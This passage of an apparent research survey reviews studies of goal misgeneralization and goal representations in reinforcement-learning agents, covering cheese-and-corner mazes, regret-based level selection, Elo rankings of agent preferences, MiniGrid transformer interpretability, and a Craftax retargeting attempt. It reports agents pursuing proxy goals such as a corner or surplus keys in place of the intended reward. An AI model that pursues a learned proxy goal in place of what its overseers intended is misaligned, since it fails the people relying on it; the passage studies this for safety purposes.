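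*Clarifying mesa-optimization* also predicts that networks trained to solve mazes or play chess will not find their answers by applying one procedure repeatedly. This prediction fits less well, because the Sokoban agent does roughly that when it extends a path. But the argument was mainly about networks without recurrence, which cannot reuse a layer, and Hobbhahn and Peigné wrote that more recurrent architectures would make them reconsider. A feedforward network that plays Sokoban would be a fairer test of the prediction. Such networks also represent plans, but Taufeeque and colleagues analysed only the DRC and warn that other architectures may learn a different algorithm.

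The label matters for safety mainly as a prediction that the agent will keep pursuing its objective in unfamiliar situations. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they assume search is enough to produce a coherent objective. The Sokoban agent gives this assumption only modest support. Its path-finding carries over to boards much larger than those in training, especially after the kernels are strengthened. But all of these boards still reward putting boxes on targets, so the agent's success shows that its abilities generalise but provides little evidence about which goal it would pursue if the reward no longer depended on the targets.

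## Maze families that measure which goal an agent learned

To find out which goal an agent has learned, researchers need levels where different goals lead to different behavior. They also need many agents to find out how the choice of training levels affects that goal. Two teams wrote their own Procgen-style mazes to meet both needs. They trained convolutional networks and inferred each agent's goal from where it went, without examining the networks' internals.

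### Three mazes with a built-in proxy goal

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* introduces three JAX environments. Each is a 13 by 13 grid in which every square has a 25% chance of being a wall. The agent observes a stack of binary grids, each marking the locations of one kind of thing. Episodes last at most 128 steps.

| Environment | What earns reward | Proxy goal | Usual training level | Distinguishing level |
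|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and Chests | Opening chests, each of which uses up a key | Collecting keys as well as chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

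A mouse that values keys for their own sake does well when there are only three keys, because it needs all of them anyway. With ten keys and three chests, it wastes time collecting keys it can't use.

The team defines a level as non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than some amount C short of the best possible true return. Other policies that are optimal for the proxy goal need not fall short. In Cheese in the Corner, the proxy goal counts only the first visit to the corner, so a mouse that stays there and misses the cheese satisfies it as well as a mouse that visits the corner and then fetches the cheese.

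The team varied α, the share of distinguishing levels in training, from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and then tested the agents on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator. The generators are slightly imprecise. In Cheese in the Corner, for example, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 18% of the usual levels and 7% of the distinguishing ones. The agent can't learn anything about its goal from such levels.

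### Why a few distinguishing levels may not be enough

The team's first theorem shows how an agent can pass training with the wrong goal. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training may end with any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, at least one of these policies pursues the proxy goal perfectly in every level. If a share β of the levels after training are distinguishing, that policy's return after training is more than β × C below the best possible.

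For example, let α be 1% and ε be 2%, and suppose a perfect mouse earns 1 in every level. A mouse that always goes to the corner and stays there earns 1 in 99 of 100 training levels and 0 in the remaining one. Its average of 0.99 is within 0.02 of the best possible average, so training may end with this mouse. If the cheese is never in the corner or on the way to it after training, the mouse earns 0.

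The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. A mouse that goes to the cheese is also acceptable, and the theorem leaves out everything about the network and the learning algorithm that might make one mouse more likely than the other. Nobody knows ε for a real training run, but the discount factor gives some idea of how weak the incentive to reach the cheese is. The team discounts rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so ignoring the cheese in 1% of levels lowers the average return about as much as taking ten unnecessary steps in every level.

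### Where ordinary training fails

The team trained a feedforward convolutional network with PPO for 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests. In ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mixture, agents in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests pursued the proxy goal unless α was at least about 10%. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough to prevent this. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that 2% was enough, but they did not test smaller shares.

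The team also measured how well agents did on the usual levels and how often they achieved the proxy goal on distinguishing levels, to rule out a loss of ability. Agents that missed the cheese still navigated well and reached the corner or the dish. The check is weaker in Keys and Chests, where the proxy goal is hard to define precisely. For that environment, the team counted the keys the mouse was carrying, since more than three suggests it collects too many.

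Choosing training levels by regret (the gap between the best possible return in a level and the agent's own) generally lowers these thresholds, because it concentrates training on levels where pursuing the proxy goal does badly. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods tested worked with an α of 1%, but in Keys and Chests, one of them did worse than ordinary training because its estimates of regret were poor.

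The thresholds also depend on details unrelated to α. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent receives six identical grids showing the dish but only one showing the cheese. The team did this to make the dish easier to learn. When the agent received one grid for each, ordinary training was fairly robust even at small values of α. The 1% threshold therefore depends partly on how prominent the dish is in the observation, and treating any of the three figures as a general safety margin would be a mistake.

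Longer training helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish with an α of 0.1%, ordinary agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. At lower values of α, they still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million. The improvement fits the theorem, since more training should bring the agent closer to the best possible return and so reduce ε.

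### Goals that change during training

An agent's goal may therefore depend on when during training researchers test it. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) tracked this change in a small grid world. The cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and at a random position in the rest. At first, the agent moved up and left with equal probability. It then reliably headed for the top left region, passing through the cheese if it could. It went directly to the cheese only in the last phase.

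At each transition, regret fell sharply while an estimate of the local learning coefficient rose. This coefficient, λ, measures the complexity of a policy. Roughly speaking, it is higher if the weights must be set more precisely for the policy to work as well as it does. Elliott and colleagues prove that an idealised learner trades complexity against regret. After n episodes, it favours the kind of policy for which

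n × G + λ × log n

is lowest, where G is the regret. The first term grows faster, so a simple policy with some regret can win early and lose later.

Suppose going to the corner has a λ of 20 and a regret of 0.1, while going to the cheese has a λ of 60 and no regret. The learner then switches from the corner to the cheese after about 3,200 episodes. If distinguishing levels are ten times rarer, the corner's regret falls to 0.01 and the switch comes after about 43,000 episodes. These numbers are invented, and real training steps do not translate directly into n. But the formula may help explain why agents that rarely encounter distinguishing levels pursue a proxy goal for so long.

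The coefficient is a property of the weights, so this study measures more than behaviour. But the coefficient is a single number for the whole policy, so it cannot show where in the network a goal is or how the network uses it.

### Ranking objects by what agents choose

In 2026, another team used 298 agents to study a much wider range of goals than a corner and a piece of cheese allow. Each maze is an 8 by 8 grid containing coloured shapes, and the agent sees it as an image of 128 by 128 pixels. Each agent is a convolutional network with 4.8 million parameters, trained with PPO.

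The team trained some agents to reach one object, such as a red cross, and others to reach one object and then a different one. In some training stages, the maze also contained a distractor, an object the agent was not supposed to reach. The training objects came in three colours and four shapes. For testing, the team added the colour green and two more shapes, which gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They tested every agent on every pair and recorded how often it reached each object or neither.

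To summarise the results, they gave each object an Elo score for each agent, as in chess ratings. If V_A and V_B are the scores of objects A and B, the probability that the agent chooses A over B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A 200-point lead therefore means the agent chooses A about 76% of the time. Reaching neither object also counts as an option, with a score of zero, so the agent usually ignores an object with a negative score.

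These scores are useful only if an agent's choices are consistent. An agent that preferred crosses to rings, rings to pluses and pluses to crosses would have no sensible ranking. To test for consistency, the team calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. One number per object is therefore enough to predict most of an agent's preferences, though this doesn't mean that the network stores such a number.

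On average, shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Agents trained on crosses were especially likely to pursue other crosses, while agents trained on black objects largely ignored black, which was also the colour of the walls. For some agents, though, colour mattered more. An agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds, whereas one trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects.

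Early goals also persisted through later training. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, but now also preferred crosses. If the two training objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the feature that was new. For example, after training on a red cross, agents that had already learned to reach a red object of another shape valued crosses much less than agents trained only on the red cross.

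### Predicting preferences from training

The team explains these patterns with a method called latent policy gradients, which replaces the network's millions of weights with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. The method simulates training on these numbers from the training history and predicts which objects the agent will choose.

In the simulation, an object's value v is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. If the object is the only one in the maze, the simulated agent reaches it with probability

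p = e^v / (1 + e^v)

Training raises p + τ × h(p) in small steps. The entropy h(p) is highest when p is 50%, so including it keeps the simulated agent from becoming too certain. With no distractor, learning stops when v reaches 1/τ. The team fitted τ at 0.698, so v stops at about 1.43 and p at about 81%.

Colour and shape share this total of 1.43, and whichever feature the network learns faster gets the larger share. The speeds come from a table of numbers fitted to the agents' choices, called the saliency matrix, which also describes how learning about one feature affects the others. In the fitted matrix, the cross is by far the strongest feature, but red is stronger than the diamond. A calculation with these numbers, starting every value at zero for simplicity, gives:

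| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The table reproduces the main findings. Training on a red cross makes crosses more valuable than red, while training on a red diamond makes red more valuable than diamonds. In the last row, the diamond keeps nearly all its value, and the cross gains much less than it would have without the earlier training because red already provides part of the required 1.43. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

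The team tested the method by predicting the choices of agents whose training histories they had left out when fitting it. They measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for perfect predictions. The average error was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for assuming that all outcomes are equally likely. Scores fitted directly to each agent's own choices gave 0.092, so the method achieved most of the possible improvement.

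The success rate is less clear because the team reports two figures for the data used in fitting. The method identifies the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, or 79.0% when the calculation ignores cases where the agent reached neither object. Ignoring those cases cannot change which object the method predicts, so the difference must come from which pairs count as near-ties. The lower figure apparently includes more pairs in which the agent seldom reached either object.

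In a harder test, the method was fitted only to agents trained in one stage, then used to predict the choices of agents trained in two. Its error was 0.185, about half the 0.378 from assuming that every choice was equally likely. This suggests that the method captures part of how preferences build up.

The method's predictions seem to depend mostly on which objects an agent trained on and little on the order of training, even though early goals persist. A version of the method that treated both stages of training as simultaneous had an error of 0.155 on the left-out histories, almost as low as the full method's. A version that considered only the last stage did much worse, with an error of 0.207.

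### How much depends on the random seed

The team trained only one agent for each training history, so it is hard to tell how much of an agent's preferences comes from its history and how much from its random seed. They argue that similarities between the many histories partly make up for this. That argument is reasonable for averages, such as the finding that shape outweighs colour, but weaker for individual agents.

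Earlier work gives reason for caution. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line and found that it preferred a yellow gem to a red line, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. Most again chose the yellow gem over a red line, but when the line was green, many chose the line and others chose the gem, although the agents differed only in their random seeds.

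The cause is probably how the image encodes colour. Yellow consists of full red and full green, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either channel. An agent that relies on the green channel can detect a green line just as well, so it appears to prefer shape, while an agent that relies on the red channel can detect only the yellow gem, so it appears to prefer colour. The network may therefore not distinguish objects by the researchers' categories of "colour" and "shape". The tests of the 298 agents avoided this particular ambiguity because the red, green and blue objects each used only one channel.

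Some seeds also produce very unusual agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Findings from a detailed study of that agent might not apply to the other 511.

They also found that an agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time in their 5 by 5 mazes, so they treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference. Any test that counts which object an agent reaches first needs a similar correction, or it will understate strong preferences.

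### What behaviour leaves open

A single Procgen checkpoint can show that an agent learned a proxy goal, but not how often training produces that goal or how rare the distinguishing levels must be for it to do so. Answering these questions takes many training runs, which the JAX mazes made practical. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, an ordinary run in Cheese in the Corner took about 40 minutes on one GPU, while a Procgen run of the same length took about a day on older hardware.

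Custom level generation also lets researchers change one thing at a time. In one test, the team built 122 copies of the same maze that differed only in the position of the cheese, and mapped where each agent succeeded. Some agents that had mostly learned to seek the cheese still did badly when it was in certain positions. An average over random mazes would not distinguish these agents from ones that do slightly worse everywhere.

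None of these measurements identifies the mechanism behind a goal. A network that always ends up in the top left corner may represent that corner as a destination, or it may just tend to move up and left. The early phases that Elliott and colleagues observed show that such a tendency can lead to something that looks more like a goal. Similarly, an agent with a high Elo score for crosses may compare the objects in front of it, or it may respond to whichever one activates its filters most strongly.

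The detailed study of the original maze network identified cheese-tracking channels in only one network. The new maze families could be used to train matched agents for the same kind of analysis, such as two networks with the same architecture and seed, one trained with enough distinguishing levels to seek the cheese and one with too few. If editing the same channels redirected both agents, the difference between their goals would have to lie in how the rest of each network uses those channels.

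## MiniGrid and similar grid worlds as small laboratories for goals and memory

The agents in the cheese mazes see the whole maze at every step, so they don't need to remember anything. In MiniGrid, a widely used collection of grid worlds, the agent normally sees only its surroundings, and tasks often have several stages. Researchers have used MiniGrid and similar grid worlds to study how a network keeps track of a goal it saw earlier or infers a goal it wasn't given.

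### A world seen from the inside

*Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes each MiniGrid world as a rectangle of tiles. Each tile is either empty or holds one object, such as a wall, door, key, ball, box, patch of lava or goal square. The agent can turn left or right, step forward, pick up or drop an object, and toggle an object such as a door. A seventh action, "done", often has no effect.

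By default, the agent earns a reward only for completing the task. In some tasks, it only has to walk across an empty room. In others, it has to cross a river of lava at the one safe point, or fetch a key to unlock a door. In the Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor*, the key is in another room and the agent has to explore to find it.

The agent usually sees a square of 7 by 7 tiles that extends ahead of it and to its sides, but not behind it. The Farama Foundation's *Memory* describes the task that relies most on this limited view. The agent starts in a small room next to an object, either a key or a ball. It then walks down a narrow hallway to a fork with a key on one side and a ball on the other, and has to go to the object that matches the one in the room. The reward is 0 for going to the wrong object and 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed) for going to the right one, so an agent that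 succeeds in half its allowed steps earns 0.55.

At the fork, the agent can no longer see the first object. A feedforward network that receives only the current view gets the same input whether that object was a key or a ball, so it can do no better than chance. To solve the task, the agent needs a hidden state or access to its earlier observations.

NAVIX, the JAX version of MiniGrid, is more than 200,000 times faster than the original in batch mode, according to its developers, and can train up to 2,048 agents in parallel on one A100 GPU. They also report that it shortens experiments from a week to 15 minutes. This speedup of about 670 times is probably the better guide for someone who needs only a few agents.

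XLand-MiniGrid, which Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues released in 2023, offers millions of MiniGrid-style tasks and reaches millions of steps per second during training. The rules and goals vary between tasks, and the agent has to discover them by trial and error. That would make it a good place to study how agents infer goals, but no published study seems to have analyzed the internal workings of a network trained in either JAX version.

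### A transformer that plays as well as it is asked to

The earliest detailed interpretability work on MiniGrid concerns transformers, which process sequences of items called tokens and use attention heads to move information from one token to another. In *Decision Transformer Interpretability* (2023), Joseph Bloom studied a decision transformer, which learns to predict the moves in recorded games. The recordings include the reward still to come at each point, so a user can later request a reward and the network will produce moves that fit it.

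Bloom trained a transformer on recorded games of a PPO agent in Dynamic Obstacles, a MiniGrid task in which the agent walks to a green goal square while obstacles move at random. Hitting an obstacle or a wall costs 1 point and ends the game. When Bloom requested a reward of 0.9, the transformer went to the goal. At 0, it stayed alive but kept away from the goal, and at −1, it ran into obstacles.

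The network had one layer with two attention heads, followed by a small feedforward block. It received only the requested reward and the current view, yet it performed more reliably than versions that also received several earlier steps. An agent with a partial view therefore needs memory only if the task depends on something that has gone out of sight.

To find out what each part did, Bloom replaced the output of one part at a time with its average. Without head 1, the network hit obstacles even when the requested reward was high. Without head 0, it entered the goal from above when it should have avoided the goal, and without the feedforward block it did so from the left. The network evidently used separate mechanisms to avoid the goal from different directions.

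Bloom also traced how the network avoids obstacles. MiniGrid describes a tile with one number for the object and another for its colour, and Bloom initially fed these numbers straight into the network. The tile directly ahead then contributes about

0.27 × object − 0.742 × colour

to the network's preference for stepping forward over turning right:

| Tile ahead | Object number | Colour number | Contribution |
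|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 1.42 |

This direct route stops the agent at walls but hardly distinguishes an obstacle from an empty tile. Head 1 compensates by using the requested reward when the tile ahead is empty, and a high request encourages a step forward. When something is in the way, the head uses the view instead, and a high object number discourages a step forward.

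The numbering also caused an error. The goal is object 8 and an obstacle is object 6, so the network's input for an obstacle is three quarters of its input for the goal. Early versions avoided obstacles but also tended to avoid the goal, until Bloom showed them the last steps of games more often. Someone who only watched such an agent might have concluded that it had learned the wrong goal, when the cause was how the researcher had encoded the objects.

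Bloom calls the analysis a proof of concept rather than rigorous evidence. He removed parts of the usual transformer and chose training settings to make the network easier to analyse. The goal was always green and in the same corner, which gave the network several ways to recognise it and made some of its behaviour hard to explain.

### Carrying a clue to the fork

Bloom's next network, MemoryDT, is a three-layer transformer that plays the Memory task. It receives the last nine steps of the game, so it can look up the clue when it reaches the fork. This is a weaker form of memory than a recurrent network's, because the transformer has to find the right earlier observation but doesn't have to select in advance what to store.

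*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator* (2023) describes how Bloom trained MemoryDT on 24,000 games played by a recurrent PPO agent. He made the agent's moves much more random in two thirds of the games so that the recordings included mistakes and recoveries. He then swapped activations between games with different clues and found that information about the clue passes from the one observation that shows it to the point where the network chooses a turn, but he had not yet worked out a full circuit.

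In *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* (2023), Bloom and Jay Bailey looked at how the network represents the clue. MemoryDT receives each view as a sum of vectors, one for each fact, such as "key at this position". Nothing in this encoding links a key seen from the start with the same key seen from further along, but they found that training had created the link. For positions where the clue can appear, the vectors for keys point in roughly one direction and those for balls in the opposite direction. They called this direction the instruction feature.

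If the network adds up evidence along this direction, a few false clues should outweigh a real one. Bloom and Bailey left the real key in the first view and added two balls at other positions where a clue can appear, a combination that never occurs in training. Most of these edits scored 0.8 to 0.9 on a scale where 1 is the effect of actually swapping the clue. Single decoys had less predictable effects. In one case, the same decoy scored 0.43 at one position and only 0.03 at another.

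Bloom and Bailey also changed the activations directly along the instruction feature, and the network's preference for left or right shifted in much the same way. The decoys also fooled a second, similar network trained on the same games. These results are good evidence that the feature affects behaviour, but how the rest of the network uses it is less clear, and they left that question for later work.

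These edits come closer to changing a goal than those in the Procgen maze, because the instruction feature determines which kind of object the agent walks to, not just where it goes. But a sceptic could reply, as with the mouse, that the edit only misleads the network, in this case about the clue.

MemoryDT also does something that looks like checking. When the clue is a key, the targets are in one particular arrangement and the requested reward is high, it hesitates at the fork. If it then always takes its most probable action, it turns round until the clue is in view again, turns back and goes to the correct object. But when Bloom requested a reward of 0 in the same situation, it turned towards the wrong object with 88% probability. Information about the clue was therefore available at the fork, so forgetting alone can't explain the second look.

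### A policy simple enough to read

Another approach is to train a policy that needs no reverse-engineering. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) replaces the policy network with a decision tree. Each split compares one number from the observation with a threshold, and each leaf gives an action. PPO trains the tree directly, with an ordinary neural network as the critic.

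Earlier methods often trained a neural network and then built a tree to imitate it. The tree could behave differently from the network, and one well-known method needs trees of about 1,000 nodes. Marton's trees average about 50 nodes, and each tree is itself the policy, so reading it shows what the agent will do.

Marton applied this method to DistShift, a MiniGrid task in which the agent has to get past lava to a goal square. During training, the lava and the goal were always in the same places. The tree contained a rule for following the wall, which was enough to reach the goal in that layout but not after the lava and the goal moved.

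After retraining on randomised layouts, the agent avoided the lava, found the goal and walked into it. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), an earlier paper on the method, shows the paths the original and retrained agents took in two such layouts. These two examples illustrate the difference but don't measure how reliable the retrained agent is.

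Marton presents this as goal misgeneralization, though it is debatable whether following a wall counts as pursuing a goal. The tree lets a reader see the faulty rule without first guessing which level would expose it.

A small tree is easy to read, but without memory it can't solve the Memory task, just as a feedforward network can't, and it has little capacity to form and compare plans. The critic is also still a neural network, so reading the tree would not reveal a split between policy and critic like the one in CoinRun.

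### Subgoals that nobody labelled

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained a six-layer transformer to predict an expert agent's moves. They used a grid world from earlier research on hierarchical reinforcement learning, not MiniGrid. The expert has to visit coloured squares in a certain order, avoiding walls and ignoring squares of other colours. Whereas Bloom gave his networks a target reward, this transformer learned from recordings that contained neither rewards nor any description of the task.

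To predict well, such a network has to infer where the expert is heading. Kobayashi and colleagues trained linear probes to read the current subgoal from the activations after each layer. The probes assigned more probability to the correct subgoal as the expert's moves provided more evidence. They improved with depth up to about the fourth layer and remained good through the last. Because the results are probability curves rather than a single accuracy, they are hard to compare with the Sokoban scores.

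To test whether they could steer the network, the researchers trained a separate controller for each subgoal. If e is the list of activations at some layer, a controller changes it to

e′ = e + U × e

where U is a matrix of learned weights. The transformer's own weights stay fixed. Switching on the right controllers in the right order made the network complete longer sequences of subgoals than it had seen in training, in new orders, with a high success rate.

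The controllers worked best near the middle of the network, although the probes could still decode the subgoal from the last layers. Bush and colleagues' nine-layer Sokoban agent showed a similar gap. By the last layers, the network has probably already used the subgoal to choose the next move.

This is among the better demonstrations of retargeting in a grid world, because the same network pursues whichever subgoal the researchers select and still finds its way around the walls. But the controllers are more powerful than the probe vectors used in Sokoban. The researchers trained them on expert games with labelled subgoals, much as in fine-tuning. The controllers' success shows that a small change can direct the network's existing skills to any of these subgoals, but not that the network normally represents its subgoal in the form the controller imposes.

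Kobayashi and colleagues then removed the labels and trained a second network, the metacontroller, to generate controllers from the recordings alone. It kept each controller active for several steps before switching, and the controllers corresponded to moving towards particular subgoals. Reinforcement learning that chose among these controllers, instead of among single moves, solved tasks with rare rewards on which ordinary fine-tuning failed. Because the metacontroller was not given the subgoals, this is useful evidence that they are a natural way to divide up the first network's behaviour.

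### A language model finds its way

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a heavily modified version of MiniGrid. They turned each grid into text, showed the whole grid to the language model GPT-OSS-20B, and asked for one move at a time. They chose a full view partly because language models, including the most advanced, did badly with a partial view and often retraced their steps. The study therefore provides little evidence about memory.

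The model handled tasks with several stages well, succeeding in every trial where it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the useless key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of trials, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress because of games described in its training text.

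They then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations just before it began to reason. A small neural network probe identified about 70% of the tiles correctly, and up to 75.7% on 11-by-11 grids, where a linear probe identified 39.1%. The decoded maps placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but the walls were unclear.

A map like this could explain some of the model's errors, because a move that is wrong in the real grid may be right on a faulty map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% on average were optimal on the decoded map. This figure is hard to judge without knowing how often such moves would be optimal on a map with random errors. Across all moves, the real grid accounted for slightly more of the model's choices than the decoded map did, averaging about 87% compared with 82.5% across grid sizes.

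The researchers also tried to decode the next ten moves from the model's activations, both before it reasoned and just afterwards. Their probe had to output all ten moves at once so that it could not build a route from its own earlier guesses. It predicted the first move correctly in 41.5% of cases before the model reasoned and in 66.5% afterwards. For five or more moves in a row, however, the activations from before the reasoning gave better predictions. The decoded map also became less accurate during reasoning, falling from 75% to 60%.

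Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model from a broad picture of the grid towards the next move. Their results fit this account, but there is little evidence for long plans. Before reasoning, the probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly in only 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would achieve about 0.1%, but it is a weak baseline. Routes through a grid often continue in a straight line, so a probe that could read only the first direction and repeated it would also beat random guessing. Baseline probes trained on the raw observation, like those Bush and colleagues used, would have been a stricter comparison.

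Attempts to change the model's moves mostly failed. The researchers replaced activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. This changed the moves only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, at the tokens describing the grid or the token just before the answer. Changing a single layer at the tokens where the probes had worked had no effect. Probes can decode the maps and plans, but nobody has shown that the model uses them in the form the probes decode.

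### Why a missing plan means little here

None of these studies found an agent that forms and compares several routes, but none of the tasks gave agents much reason to. The Memory task has only four versions and one important choice. In a task with a key and a door, an agent can do well with a few rules, such as going to the key if it is in view, going to the door once it has the key, and otherwise exploring. Even avoiding lava, which ends the game, usually only requires checking the next tile. Most other mistakes are reversible, since the agent can walk back or pick up what it has dropped. If researchers searched such an agent for plans and found none, the most likely explanation would be that it had never needed any.

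Only Marton's tree learned MiniGrid by reinforcement learning. Bloom's transformers learned by predicting another agent's moves, as did the transformer that Kobayashi and colleagues probed, and GPT-OSS-20B received only a prompt. A network that predicts an expert has to represent the expert's goal whenever the goal affects the next move, but an agent always rewarded for the same goal can learn fixed responses that reach it without representing it separately, as the wall-follower did. Subgoals that are clear in a predictor may therefore be absent from an agent trained by trial and error.

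Decision trees could help researchers choose tasks for studying memory and planning. If a tree with about 50 nodes and no memory does as well as a neural network, the task requires neither memory nor much planning. A task on which such trees fail but recurrent networks succeed would be more useful. Researchers would then have to separate the need for memory from the need for planning, for example by letting the tree see the whole grid and checking whether it still fails.

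## Craftax: searching for goals in a transformer agent

MiniGrid's tasks are short, and a few rules are enough to solve most of them. Craftax is a much longer survival game with dozens of interdependent tasks, so an agent has more reason to switch between goals. One researcher trained a transformer agent to play Craftax and tried to change what it pursued. Editing the agent's activations failed, but replacing a small share of its weights worked. It is unclear whether those weights hold anything like a goal.

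### A survival game with nine floors

Craftax is based on Crafter, a two-dimensional game from 2021 that works like a simplified Minecraft. The player explores a randomly generated map of forests, lakes and mountains, and has to eat, drink, sleep and fight off zombies and skeletons. Crafter has 22 achievements, each worth one point the first time the player completes it in an episode.

Many achievements require others. To mine a diamond, the player needs an iron pickaxe. Making one takes wood, coal and iron, with a crafting table and a furnace nearby. Before that, the player must make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone, and make a stone pickaxe.

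Matthews and colleagues rewrote Crafter in JAX as Craftax-Classic, then extended it into Craftax. The full game has nine floors connected by ladders, from the surface down through dungeons and mines to a final boss. It has 65 achievements, 43 actions and 19 kinds of creature. Potion effects change between episodes, so the player has to drink the potions to find out what they do. One of the game's designers needed about five hours of play to first complete every achievement in a single run.

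The agent sees only a window of 9 by 11 squares around the player. In the symbolic version, which runs about ten times faster than the version with pictures, each observation is a list of 8,268 numbers. They describe the blocks and creatures in view, the player's inventory, and needs such as health and hunger.

Achievements in Craftax are worth 1, 3, 5 or 8 points depending on difficulty, for a total of 226. The agent also loses 0.1 for each point of health lost and gains 0.1 for each point recovered. Matthews and colleagues first made every achievement worth one point, but agents usually died soon after entering the dungeons and learned to stay out of them. With the graded rewards, stronger agents go underground more often and kill fewer zombies, which live only on the surface. An agent's apparent goals in Craftax therefore depend on the relative rewards for different tasks.

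### Speed and scores

When Matthews and colleagues trained PPO agents on a single machine, Craftax-Classic ran 257 times faster than Crafter, and Craftax ran 169 times faster. *The Craftax Benchmark*, the project's website, attributes most of the gain to running many copies of the game in parallel. The main benchmark allows a billion steps of training, which would take a person more than six years of continuous play at five steps per second.

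In Craftax-Classic, a PPO agent reaches about 90% of the maximum reward within this budget, so researchers can study a fairly competent agent there. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) does this by examining an agent's critic.

Craftax itself is much harder. After a billion steps, Matthews and colleagues' agents had learned most of the basic achievements but made no progress on the two hardest classes. Training their best agent ten times longer barely helped. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, November 2025) reported the best agent's average as 18% of the maximum reward.

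Agents trained by reinforcement learning have improved only a little since then. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports an average return of 43.9, about 19% of 226. Its best agent reached 48.8, about 22%, but at each step that agent received a list of the actions that would have an effect. Scores are far lower with only a million steps of training. The method in *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) reached 7.09%, more than the earlier methods it was compared with.

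A language model achieved the highest of these recent scores. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) gave language models a text map of the surroundings, a guide to the game and a memory for plans and landmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 15.8% over five episodes, and GPT-6 Astra reached 51.4% in the one episode it played. But outside researchers cannot examine GPT-6 Astra's internals to look for goals, and the agents whose internals they can examine are small and still fail at most of the game.

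### Why Craftax looked better than Sokoban

The search for goals in Craftax started from "retargeting the search", a 2022 proposal by Wentworth. If a capable agent contains a general procedure for working out how to reach a goal, people could make the agent safe by replacing the goal and keeping the procedure. *Looking for Goal Representations in an RL Agent*, another project based on this idea, points out that this requires knowing which goal the agent should have and how it encodes goals internally.

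The Sokoban agent plans, but always toward the same goal of putting boxes on targets. *Searching for Goals*, the 2025 write-up of the Craftax study, calls retargeting infeasible in Sokoban. This may be too strong, since researchers could try to change the filters that start paths at targets. But because the agent only ever had one goal, its training did not require it to keep that goal separate from its planning method.

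Craftax has no single end goal, and an agent can use the same navigation, combat and survival skills for many tasks, such as hunting cows or looking for iron. Many tasks also create subgoals. To make a pickaxe, an agent needs a crafting table, which requires wood. The researcher hoped such a game would lead an agent to develop long-term reasoning that could be aimed at different goals.

A weakness in this argument is that the agent could do well without keeping track of a current goal. Nobody tells it which task to do next, and its reward is the sum over all tasks, so it could take whichever opportunity looks best at each step.

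In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) trained agents that receive a goal as input, unlike the agent in *Searching for Goals*. Their version of Craftax has 512 goals, such as standing next to a tree, holding exactly five pieces of wood or making a diamond pickaxe. An agent has to behave differently depending on the goal it receives, so a researcher looking for goals would at least know that the agent distinguishes them.

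### Probes that did no better than the observation

The agent is a Gated Transformer-XL with about 5 million parameters. It processes a buffer of past observations, so it can use information that is no longer in view. The researcher trained it with PPO for a billion steps on symbolic observations, following what was then the best recipe for Craftax. The 18% figure apparently comes from that recipe.

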